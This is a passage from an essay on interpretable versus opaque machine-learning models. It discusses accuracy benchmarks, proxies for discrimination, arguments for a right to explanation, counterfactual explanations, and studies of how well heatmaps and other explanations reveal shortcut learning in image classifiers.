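Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model whenever an interpretable one performs as well. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. The effect of either rule depends on how often an interpretable model can match the performance of an opaque one.

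In theory, limiting the choice to readable models can't improve the best available accuracy and may reduce it. *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) cites a mathematical version of this argument. Rudin replies that if many different models are almost equally accurate (the Rashomon effect), at least one of them is probably simple. This makes an accurate, readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one for any given task.

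One of her examples is a list of three rules that is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years for

1. men aged 18 to 20,
2. people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
3. anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The algorithm that produced it, CORELS, searches for the list that minimises

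(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, a further rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Caruana and colleagues compared AUC on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

| | Pneumonia deaths | Readmissions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
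| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairwise terms matched or beat the opaque models on both tasks. But the readmission model has 4,456 terms, and nobody is likely to read them all. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that raised the risk most for each of three patients. A bad pattern that affects few people could easily go unnoticed.

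Wider comparisons on tabular data (data in rows and columns, like loan records) have had mixed results. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), EBM had the highest average AUC over 40 data sets, 0.9188, just ahead of two popular kinds of boosted trees, LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168). Its lead came from the 16 synthetic data sets, and the published averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001 on the other 24. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that EBM beat XGBoost on a collection of regression tasks (predicting a number), but that the best opaque models did better than EBM.

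EBM did worse in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 data sets that ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. With tuning, EBM scored 1292, XGBoost scored 1446, and the top entry, a neural network, scored 1569. On the usual Elo scale, EBM would lose to XGBoost on about 71% of data sets and to the top entry on about 83%. These ratings count wins regardless of margin. Opaque models have since improved. In *Seldon TFM family* (2026), the leaders on TabArena are tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance for use on many different tables.

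Performance varies a good deal among readable models. Linear models scored only 919 in the 2025 ranking. On one data set in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression had an F1 of 0.358, compared with 0.932 for a single decision tree and 0.974 for XGBoost. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models do well on small data sets but fall behind when the outcome depends on many inputs in combination. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets and found no stable ranking for classification, so a bank would have to try several.

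A bank that uses boosted trees would therefore often lose little accuracy by switching to an EBM. The loss is probably larger when the EBM is compared with the best opaque models of 2026. Rudin's weaker rule would at least require the bank to measure the loss.

Comparing models on a fixed data set may also undervalue readable ones. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on such a data set. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

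### Images and text

A curve for each input is no use for a photograph, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin describes a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training set. The network uses these similarities to make its prediction, rather than generating an explanation afterwards. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on.

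They are still harder to read than an additive model. A viewer can see that the network matched two heads, but not whether it matched them by colour, shape or background.

Few readable alternatives to black-box models exist for text. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, still favour simple models where they work, but consider them hard to build for images and text. They suggest that an equally good simple version of a large general-purpose model may not exist. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her examples mostly used tabular data with meaningful inputs.

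### A proxy that everyone can read

A readable model can still discriminate through a proxy that nobody recognises. The three arrest rules don't mention race, but age and criminal history correlate with race in all of Rudin's data sets. Any racial bias in arrests, which could distort the COMPAS figures, would also affect the rule about "more than three prior offences". Rudin argues that people can detect and debate such bias more easily when they can see the rules. This is true if they already know how police make arrests, which the rules don't show.

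Proxies are harder to spot when spread over many curves. Suppose a loan model has 40 inputs, and eight of them, such as type of phone contract and years at the current address, each add 0.1 to the score of a typical minority applicant. No single curve looks alarming, but together they add 0.8, as much as a missed payment in the short loan formula, and raise a predicted 15% risk of default to 28%.

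An additive model does make this easy to measure once the bank knows its applicants' ethnicity. The gap between the groups' average scores is exactly the sum of the gaps on each curve:

gap = Σⱼ [average of fⱼ(xⱼ) in the minority − average of fⱼ(xⱼ) in the majority]

The bank can then see which curves contribute most. This combines an outcome test with a readable model, and neither would be enough alone.

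Removing a proxy takes care. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining the model changes the other curves, because the inputs are correlated. If the bank deleted the postcode field and retrained, the branch where people applied might become the proxy instead. Deleting the postcode's curve from the finished model leaves the other curves unchanged.

### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

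Babic and Cohen call post hoc explanations "insincere-by-design". In their example, a prisoner asks a clerk why a judge denied parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the lack of one as the reason. The pattern fits the decisions, as a blue T-shirt would have if everyone released had worn one, but the judge may never have thought about diplomas.

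The comparison accurately describes a second model fitted only to past decisions, like the one in Rudin's race example. It describes LIME less well, because LIME reruns the model on altered inputs. This is like letting the clerk repeat the hearing with a different T-shirt, in which case the clerk would soon see that the shirt made no difference.

Their argument also rests on a distinction between motivating reasons, which led to a decision, and normative reasons, which would justify it whether or not they played any part. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that a bank can properly give a refused applicant any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low income, even if something else drove the refusal.

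Babic and Cohen reply with the example of an imaginary judge who sentences Black defendants more harshly out of racism and tells each of them that they showed no remorse. Lack of remorse may be a good reason for a longer sentence, but this judge never applies it to white defendants. Each sentence looks justified on its own, and the racism appears only when someone compares cases. This is a strong objection to using justifications to look for bias, since a biased decision-maker can often find an acceptable reason.

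Babic and Cohen think interpretable models should be the default, and perhaps required for allocating organs and in criminal justice, even if they are somewhat less accurate. They think it would be unreasonable to demand that judges disclose their motives, because people often don't know their own. But the factors that drive an interpretable model can be read, so they think people should insist on knowing them where possible. They don't call for a general ban on opaque models, because it could hold back innovation and sometimes reduce accuracy.

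By 2026 Babic and Cohen, now writing with Savulescu, put more weight on justification. They argue that people can trust a reliable model they don't understand if its decisions are ethically justifiable. In one example, an algorithm places 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 younger, healthier Black patients in the queue for a kidney. The order of the queue alone makes this very hard to defend. But the racist judge would be harder to catch this way, because each sentence comes with an acceptable reason and someone would first have to think of comparing defendants by race.

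## The view that opacity wrongs people even when the model is fair

A person can have a complaint about a decision even if it is ethically justifiable, as Babic, Cohen and Savulescu require. Vaassen argues that an opaque model can undermine people's autonomy, their ability to shape their lives according to their own plans, even when it is reliable and fair. For example, an applicant refused by a bank may agree that the decision was right but not know what to change before applying again.

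Earlier writers on explainability had mostly overlooked this. Vaassen cites a review of more than 100 texts that lists 28 things people want from explainable AI, none of which is the ability of affected people to influence decisions in line with their own goals. In *Explanation and agency*, Jongepier and Keymolen similarly complain that researchers have written much more about what explanations are than about why anyone should have a right to them.

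### Causes a person can grasp

Vaassen defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that the person "is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes". Vaassen takes the idea of causal explanation from the philosopher James Woodward's interventionism, in which X causally explains Y if changing X, while leaving the other causes alone, changes Y or the chance of Y. If better references would have improved someone's chances of getting a job, with everything else in the application the same, their poor references help to explain the rejection. Likewise, the postcode helps to explain why the 800 trees refused the applicant on £30,000, because changing it alone reverses the decision.

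To understand such an explanation, a person has to know what the causes were and how changing them would change the outcome. They don't need to know the mechanism, just as people can use a volume switch without knowing how it works. The model also doesn't need a component labelled "references", because an input can affect the outcome even if its influence is spread over thousands of parameters.

Some true causal explanations are useless. Telling an applicant that they got a rejection letter because they applied doesn't help them, and neither does listing the numbered nodes that were active inside a neural network.

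Vaassen then draws on research in philosophy and psychology which suggests that people value causal explanations because these explanations help them predict and influence what happens. Someone who knows that poor references cost them a job can expect similar employers to reject them too, and can look for better references. A person who can't grasp the causes of a decision doesn't know how to influence it. That last point follows from Vaassen's definition of opacity, so the dispute is about how much this ignorance matters.

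### GOV-1

Vaassen separates this concern from worries about error and bias by imagining GOV-1, a system that handles every application for a government job. Applicants fill in a questionnaire, and GOV-1 picks the best candidate, but nobody knows how it weighs the answers. Careful analysis has shown that neither a team of people nor another algorithm would choose better. The system is also fair. Rejected applicants can have their applications reconsidered without AI, the government answers for any mistakes, and the public trusts the results.

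A student who wants a government career therefore can't plan for one. An exchange programme might count for more than high grades, and leaving the student union to take an extra maths course might have been a mistake. Students also can't weigh a career against other uses of their time, such as friends, a family or learning the sitar, if they don't know what the career requires.

One could reply that if GOV-1 really picks the best candidates, the student can assume that getting better at government work should usually help. However, Vaassen notes that GOV-1 might give weight to things that seem irrelevant to the job. The complaint is therefore strongest when a model's criteria are hard to guess. A bank that secretly counts missed payments disrupts people's plans less than one that secretly counts their type of phone contract.

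### Why the loss might matter

One of Vaassen's three reasons for taking the concern seriously is that solving the other problems with opaque models doesn't automatically solve this one. Developers could make a model reliable and fair, and add a right of appeal, without telling applicants anything about which factors affect the outcome. Vaassen concedes that in practice the developers would need some insight into the model to do this, so the autonomy case may not be fully independent of the detection case.

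Autonomy is important in moral philosophy, including in the work of Kant and Mill, but philosophers disagree about what it consists of. On John Christman's account, autonomous desires have to fit a person's rational beliefs, and a belief can be rational without being true. A student who reasonably but wrongly believes that GOV-1 favours political science over physics might therefore count as autonomous. Vaassen replies that even Christman denies autonomy to people whose beliefs come from a manipulator's distorted information, if they would object to how they formed those beliefs. This is only a partial answer, because keeping a rule secret is different from lying about it. Taylor suggests that anyone who objects to the word "autonomy" can say instead that explanations help people pursue their goals. That avoids the dispute but makes the loss sound less serious.

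The last reason concerns responsibility. According to Vaassen, people are responsible for an outcome only if what they intend is reliably connected to what happens. A candidate who doesn't know which skills to improve has a weaker connection, so it makes less sense to hold them responsible for failing to get the job.

### Which facts about a model people need

To plan, people need to know which differences in the input reliably go with differences in the outcome. Vaassen contrasts two imaginary patterns. In the first, a Twitter handle without numerals raises the chance of success by 0.02%, but only for white women with a law degree from a foreign university. Hardly anyone would benefit from knowing this. In the second, people can get a government job without a degree only if they score above 150 on an IQ test and can show that they are unwilling to believe conspiracy theories. This is useful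 to know because it means that nearly everyone needs a degree to get such a job.

People also need this information in advance. An explanation that comes with the rejection letter is too late for someone who has spent three years on the wrong degree. In the bank's short formula, for instance, one missed payment counts as much as £16,000 a year in income. A 20-year-old who knew this might take much more care to pay bills on time.

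Vaassen suggests putting a "glass box" around the system to record its inputs and outputs and report how they vary together. Applicants don't need the source code or parameter values. It also isn't enough for decision-makers to state their intentions. A hiring committee with an implicit bias may regularly mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names without any member meaning to, and candidates would have good reason to want to know this.

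The people who use a model need different information from the people it affects. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that opaque AI can undermine the autonomy of professionals as well. A radiologist can see when a patient isn't holding their breath during an MRI and pause the scan. AI systems rarely give a comparable sign that something is wrong, so a loan officer has little basis for deciding when to overrule one. A warning that the model is unreliable for a certain kind of case would help the officer, but it wouldn't tell the applicant how to get a loan.

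### Advice for a refused borrower

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, want explanations to help people affected by a decision understand it, contest it, and see what would have to change for them to get a better result. They propose counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change that would have led to the desired outcome. A case study for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, gives the example of a bank telling someone that it refused them a loan because they earn £30,000 and would have approved it if they earned £45,000.

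*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) calls both kinds of explanation "feature-highlighting" because they point out particular inputs that mattered to one decision. It reports that many businesses, regulators and legal scholars had come to prefer counterfactuals for explaining machine learning.

Suppose f(x) is the predicted risk for an applicant x, and the bank refuses anyone whose risk is above a limit t. The counterfactual is then the altered application x′ that solves

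minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ t

where d measures the size of the change. For the short loan formula, t is 20%, and the applicant on £30,000 has a risk of 25%. Changes in income and in missed payments come in different units, so one way to compare them is to divide each change by how much that input typically varies between applicants. Suppose this is £12,000 for income and 1 for each of the other two inputs.

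| Change | New risk | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to £35,800 | 19.9% | 0.48 |
| No missed payments | 13% | 1 |
| Unmarked postcode | 15% | 1 |

By this measure the rise in income is the smallest change, so the bank would tell the applicant to earn £35,800. But the applicant may not be able to get the 19% pay rise this requires. If the bank counts only payments missed in the past two years and the applicant missed theirs 15 months ago, they could instead pay their bills on time for another nine months and reapply.

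Vaassen takes up Rudin's point that the smallest change for an algorithm may not be the easiest for a person, since only some people can find a better-paid job more easily than they can move house. Vaassen therefore thinks applicants should get a range of realistic options, but leaves open whether this is practical.

A second problem is that the advice applies only to the current model. If the bank lowers its limit to 18% before the applicant returns, an income of £35,800 will no longer be enough, but a clean payment record still will. Advice to make the smallest change is often the least dependable because it usually leaves little margin. Vaassen argues that Wachter and colleagues also don't explain why it matters morally that people can influence decisions, and offers an argument meant to fill this gap.

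### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

Vredenburgh, in *The right to explanation*, also wants people to be able to plan, but treats planning as one of three abilities that make up "informed self-advocacy". The other two are representing one's interests to decision-makers and holding them to account for mistakes or unfairness. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers couldn't find anyone to explain why they had lost their jobs. An explanation might have helped a dismissed teacher to appeal, a colleague to avoid dismissal, and both to argue for a better way of rating teachers.

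Vredenburgh argues that an interest gives rise to a right only if the interest is serious, widespread and under threat, the right would protect it better than the alternatives, and nobody could reasonably reject the burdens the right imposes. She thinks the interest in explanations meets these conditions in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. These include private institutions as well as the state, if they distribute goods that matter for justice.

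Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfairness alone does not enable people to hold institutions to account, and discusses the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would probably have done nothing. Vredenburgh concludes that people also need a "normative" explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for using it. For instance, if an employer had to say that it uses credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, applicants could question whether the scores indicate it.

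For planning, she asks for causal explanations that are more general than a counterfactual about a single decision. A bank, for example, would outline its rules and say what tends to make people repay their loans.

Vredenburgh considers the dilemma that simple explanations may be too inaccurate to help, while accurate ones may be too complicated to use, and writing one for each person would be expensive. She proposes combining general rules with experts people can consult for free. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate", and they no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing.

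Knowing the general rule an algorithm follows is sometimes enough to correct its mistakes. The Australian government used an algorithm to detect welfare overpayments by spreading each person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six. The algorithm would treat them as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while they were out of work and entitled to benefits. *The Right to Explanation* notes that once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debts without an explanation of their own case.

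General rules are less helpful when a model has many exceptions. "Keep a clean payment record" is good advice for the applicant if the bank uses the short formula, but a bank using the 800 trees would refuse them even with a clean record. Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations can be useless or harmful. For high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute things people are entitled to, she would forbid opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to comply.

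### Gaming a known rule

Publishing a rule can make it less reliable. Vaassen notes that if GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, students will join just to improve their chances. The clubs may then become worse at teaching the skills that made membership a good sign.

The same could happen to a lender. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants with monthly phone contracts, 5% of whom default, and 1,000 with prepaid phones, 15% of whom default. The bank announces that it prefers monthly contracts, and half of the prepaid users switch without any change in their finances. The contract group now has 1,500 people and 125 likely defaulters, which raises its default rate from 5% to 8.3%. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a summary of research on this kind of problem, in which a classifier becomes less accurate when counterfactual explanations help people change its decisions.

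Vredenburgh replies that causal explanations encourage people to change what matters. Learning to manage debts, unlike changing phone contract, makes someone a safer borrower. This reply works if the bank's model uses the real causes of repayment. If it uses proxies, an applicant could follow the advice, become a safe borrower and still be refused. The bank would then have to reveal the proxies, which would invite gaming, or stop using them.

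Gaming can also favour the rich. If attending an expensive private university improves a person's chances with GOV-1, publishing this fact mainly helps those who can afford the fees, and Vaassen accepts that keeping it secret might be justified. But secrecy has a similar drawback, because well-connected families may already know the rule. Vredenburgh notes that dominant groups keep positions of power partly by hoarding such knowledge, which is one of her reasons for wanting free experts.

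Vaassen mentions a further drawback, based on work by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. If experts have to give reasons that everyone can understand, they may stop using good reasons that only other experts can appreciate. Similarly, a demand for explanations might push institutions towards less reliable models. Vaassen does not claim to have solved these problems, or that transparency should come before everything else, only that it has moral weight.

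### Factors that nobody can change

Many decisive factors, such as age, are outside a person's control. A postcode can be nearly as hard to change for someone who can't afford to move, and it is the main obstacle for the applicant turned down by the 800-tree model.

Taylor argues that such knowledge still supports autonomy. A person whose health insurer turns them down because of an existing condition can look for another insurer or vote to change the healthcare system. If a lottery decided the matter, they can stop wondering what they did wrong. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *What we informationally owe each other*, also base rights to information on more than the ability to act, appealing to "cognitive agency", which concerns people's understanding of their own situation.

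These replies show that the information has some value, but less than it has for someone who can change the result. The applicant in the marked postcode might reasonably care more about getting rid of the rule than about understanding it. Vredenburgh makes the related point that when there are few routes to something people badly want, it may be better to create more routes than to give everyone detailed advice on competing for the existing ones.

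### Is there a right to an explanation?

One can accept that explanations are valuable without thinking that everyone has a right to them. Grant, Behrends and Basl argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that using automated systems sometimes breaches duties of consideration that decision-makers owe to the people they decide about. Some of these duties concern evidence, and a decision-maker may breach them by ignoring available evidence or relying on morally inadmissible evidence. Others are practical and concern matters such as the rule for turning evidence into a decision.

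This view and Vaassen's differ over a bank that understands its model perfectly but keeps it secret. The bank could give every applicant proper consideration and still leave them unable to plan. Another bank might publish an accurate list of the factors that change its decisions without ever asking whether it ought to use them. Its applicants could plan, but they might not have received the consideration they were owed. Both complaints seem legitimate, and explaining a decision to the applicant directly addresses only the complaint about planning.

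Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject a right to explanation in most cases. They consider a right to have a specific decision explained, a right based on the idea that public institutions owe citizens reasons they can accept, and a right to a higher-level account of the whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to achieve what people want from it. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies in other areas of science. They allow exceptions, such as when only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think these are too rare to support a general right.

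Their complaint about singling out automation has little force against Vredenburgh, because her argument applies to any institution with opaque rules, whether or not it uses an algorithm. Their claim that other methods would provide the same benefits better is a more serious challenge. If many lenders used different criteria, a refusal from one would matter less, and Vredenburgh herself thinks this would reduce the need for personalised explanations. But GOV-1 has no competitors, and it is hard to see what could replace an explanation for a student who wants to work for the government.

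Taylor thinks there is a good moral case for explanations but doubts that it amounts to a right, because the benefits would have to justify the burden of providing them. It may be impossible to identify what made the difference in a very complex system's decision. A general right would also require banks, hospitals and governments to reveal far more about their decisions than they ever have. These objections are weaker against a limited right to know the main factors that applicants can change. A bank can often find these factors by rerunning its model on altered applications, without finding anything that counts as the model's reasons.

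Even those who accept that opacity harms autonomy may think it is sometimes justified. In *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, Lara (2025) agrees that opacity harms autonomy in principle, but argues that a less strict reading of the ideas behind the demand for explanations allows exceptions, and proposes three principles for regulating opaque systems. One plausible exception is a model that decides which patients get emergency surgery first, if it saves more lives than any model people can understand. Hardly anyone plans their life around such a ranking, so leaving it unexplained would do little harm to patients' autonomy. A secret lending rule is harder to justify, because people make choices about work, housing and debt for years before they apply for a loan.

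## Whether explanations reveal a bias nobody suspected

People may want to understand a lending rule even if it is fair, but explanations help detect bias only if they expose something wrong. This use of explanations assumes that they show which factors drove an output and that people will recognise a bad factor when they see it. The husky study gave this some support, but its students already had hints about the snow, and someone examining a real model may have no such hints.

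### Horses with source tags

Researchers often call a model that gets its right answers from irrelevant cues a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' facial expressions and couldn't answer without seeing their faces. The problem remains common. A 2026 review, *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, lists examples from image recognition, medical imaging and language models.

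One of the best-known modern cases also involves horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, examined two image classifiers, a neural network and an older type of model. Both did very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. To see what the classifiers relied on, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that divides the model's output f(x) among the pixels of the image:

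f(x) = Σₚ Rₚ

Rₚ is pixel p's share, and colouring each pixel by its share produces a heatmap. For pictures of horses, the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The older model's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag naming their source.

The researchers then checked this by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag made the older model much less confident that the picture showed a horse, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its prediction from "car" to "horse".

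This is good evidence that explanations can reveal an unsuspected bias. People rarely look through thousands of training pictures, and nobody had noticed the tags. The usual accuracy test had not revealed them either.

But the same researchers missed a fault in the neural network when they read its heatmaps by eye, although they went through all 20 types of object in the collection. They found it only with a program called SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. One group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the padding, the filler that software adds at the edges to make a picture square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's predictions.

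### X-rays from two different sources

In 2020, several research groups reported that AI could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained models in the same way to find out what such models learn (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2021). The 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from websites and the figures of scientific papers, while more than 112,000 X-rays of other patients came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

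The models did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources but lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on images from elsewhere, even though the Spanish images all came from one region.

Heatmaps helped show why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows that someone had drawn on the image, or the image's edges. The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make X-rays of healthy lungs look like COVID-19 cases and vice versa. It often added or removed the same letters and arrows. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, the models' predictions changed more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

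In this case, an outcome test revealed the problem and explanations helped to locate it. The researchers also knew roughly where to look because they knew how the data had been put together. They argue that testing a model at another hospital is not always enough, since some shortcuts work in both places. For example, if men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model could score well at both by recognising the patient's sex. They conclude that explanations should be a precondition for using such models in clinics. Their results support using explanations alongside tests at other hospitals, but heatmaps that look fine would not have been enough to show that a model was sound.

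Researchers can also look for shortcuts without explaining a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each specialise in one possible shortcut, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If such a network can separate the positive X-rays in a collection from the negative ones, a diagnostic model could use the same shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one popular collection of COVID-19 X-rays and neither in three others. However, someone has to think of a shortcut before they can build a network to detect it.

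### Race in medical scans

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task that radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. The networks reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Nobody could locate the pattern the networks were using.

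The researchers tested several possible explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached at most 0.65. The networks could still predict race from images so heavily filtered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays.

Heatmaps didn't show how the models predicted race from X-rays, because no part of the image mattered consistently. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the areas the heatmaps highlighted, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image.

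A diagnostic model could therefore use information about race without its heatmaps showing anything unusual. If it treated lung X-rays from Black patients differently, the heatmap might still highlight the lungs, as a doctor would expect. This is a more serious problem than a model giving weight to postcodes, which an examiner can compare with a map of where ethnic groups live.

The networks in this study had been trained to predict race, so their success doesn't prove that diagnostic models use it. Gichoya and colleagues think diagnostic models do use race, partly because earlier research found that AI reading chest X-rays was more likely to wrongly label Black and female patients as healthy. The result may not extend to every type of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks that analysed heart ultrasound videos predicted age and sex well,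 but predicted race less accurately, and not reliably at other hospitals. They seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups.

Gichoya and colleagues recommend outcome tests as the remedy. They want developers to check how well medical models perform for patients of different races, sexes and ages, and they want hospitals to record self-reported race so that developers can make these comparisons.

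### Faults planted on purpose

Success stories such as the horse tags are little help in judging how often explanations miss a fault, because people can't report faults they didn't notice. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by building faults into models and testing whether explanations revealed them. Their motivating example was an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

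The researchers used three tasks: judging a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in a knee X-ray, and telling ten breeds of dog apart. For each faulty model, they added an irrelevant signal (a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for instance, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty.

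To confirm that a model had learned to rely on a signal c as a sign of class j, the researchers calculated a "spurious score":

score = P(model assigns x with c added to class j | model does not assign x to class j)

Here x is an image without the signal. If a model assigns none of 100 hand X-rays to the pre-puberty class when they have no tag, and 90 of them when they have one, its score is 0.9. The researchers counted a model as faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if its scores were below 0.1 for every signal and class.

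The study tested three types of explanation. Four feature attribution methods produced heatmaps. A concept method measured how strongly a class depended on a concept, such as a particular bone or the hospital tag, which the examiner chose and illustrated with example images. The last method ranked the training images by their influence on a given prediction.

### Three measures of whether an explanation helps

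Let E(x) be a model's explanation for image x, and let S measure how similar two explanations are. Adebayo and colleagues defined three measures:

known signal = S(E_faulty(x with signal), ideal explanation)

cause for concern = S(E_faulty(x without signal), E_sound(x without signal))

false alarm = S(E_sound(x with signal), E_faulty(x with signal))

An ideal explanation highlights only the signal, so the known-signal measure should be high and the other two should be low.

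The cause-for-concern measure represents an examiner who doesn't know about the signal and happens to look only at images without it. In the loan example, some clerks left the missed-payments field empty unless a loan had gone bad. An examiner might read explanations only for applicants whose field was filled in. If those explanations looked just like a sound model's, the examiner would have no reason to suspect anything.

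For heatmaps, the researchers used a standard measure of how alike two images look. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. In the hand X-rays, three of the heatmap methods gave much the same results, while the fourth, guided backpropagation, stood apart:

| | Tag: three methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: three methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
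|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern (low is good) | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm (low is good) | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

When an image contained the tag, the faulty model's heatmap usually highlighted it. The blurred background barely showed up, so an examiner would probably have missed it even when looking at a blurred image and suspecting the blur. Heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag for sound models, even though those models ignored it, so someone who relied on the heatmaps might reject a sound model.

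The concept method revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it didn't reveal the blur. When they tested only the bones a radiologist would check, the results for faulty and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. The ranking method ranked tagged training images at the top if the examiner asked about a tagged image, but an examiner who didn't suspect the tag would have no reason to ask about one.

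Adebayo and colleagues tested a program that proposes concepts by itself. It cuts images into segments and treats each type of segment as a possible concept. It separated the tag from the rest of the image in only a quarter of the examples, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The researchers conclude that none of the methods reliably reveals a signal the examiner doesn't already know about. The heatmap figures support this less clearly. On their own scale, 0.35 to 0.39 is only weak similarity, so the faulty model's heatmaps did look different from the sound model's, even on images without a tag. This difference would probably not help an examiner, who usually has only one model and no other to compare it with. Two sound models might also produce rather different heatmaps.

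### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to assess models that identified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and about a quarter were unfamiliar with the subject. Only some were warned about possible irrelevant signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

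| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and who saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty models. Without a warning, no type of explanation led people to reject them. Even people who knew what to look for gave the faulty models a middling 3 when they used heatmaps, the most common type of explanation for images.

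The explanations were still of some use. People who had no warning and no explanation rated the faulty models 4, while those with an explanation rated them 3. For influential training images, the lower rating may reflect general doubt, because participants also rated the sound models 3. But people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the sound models 4, so they seem to have noticed some sign of a problem in the faulty ones. These ratings might have led a company to reject a faulty model if it required strong approval before use, but not if it waited for someone to object.

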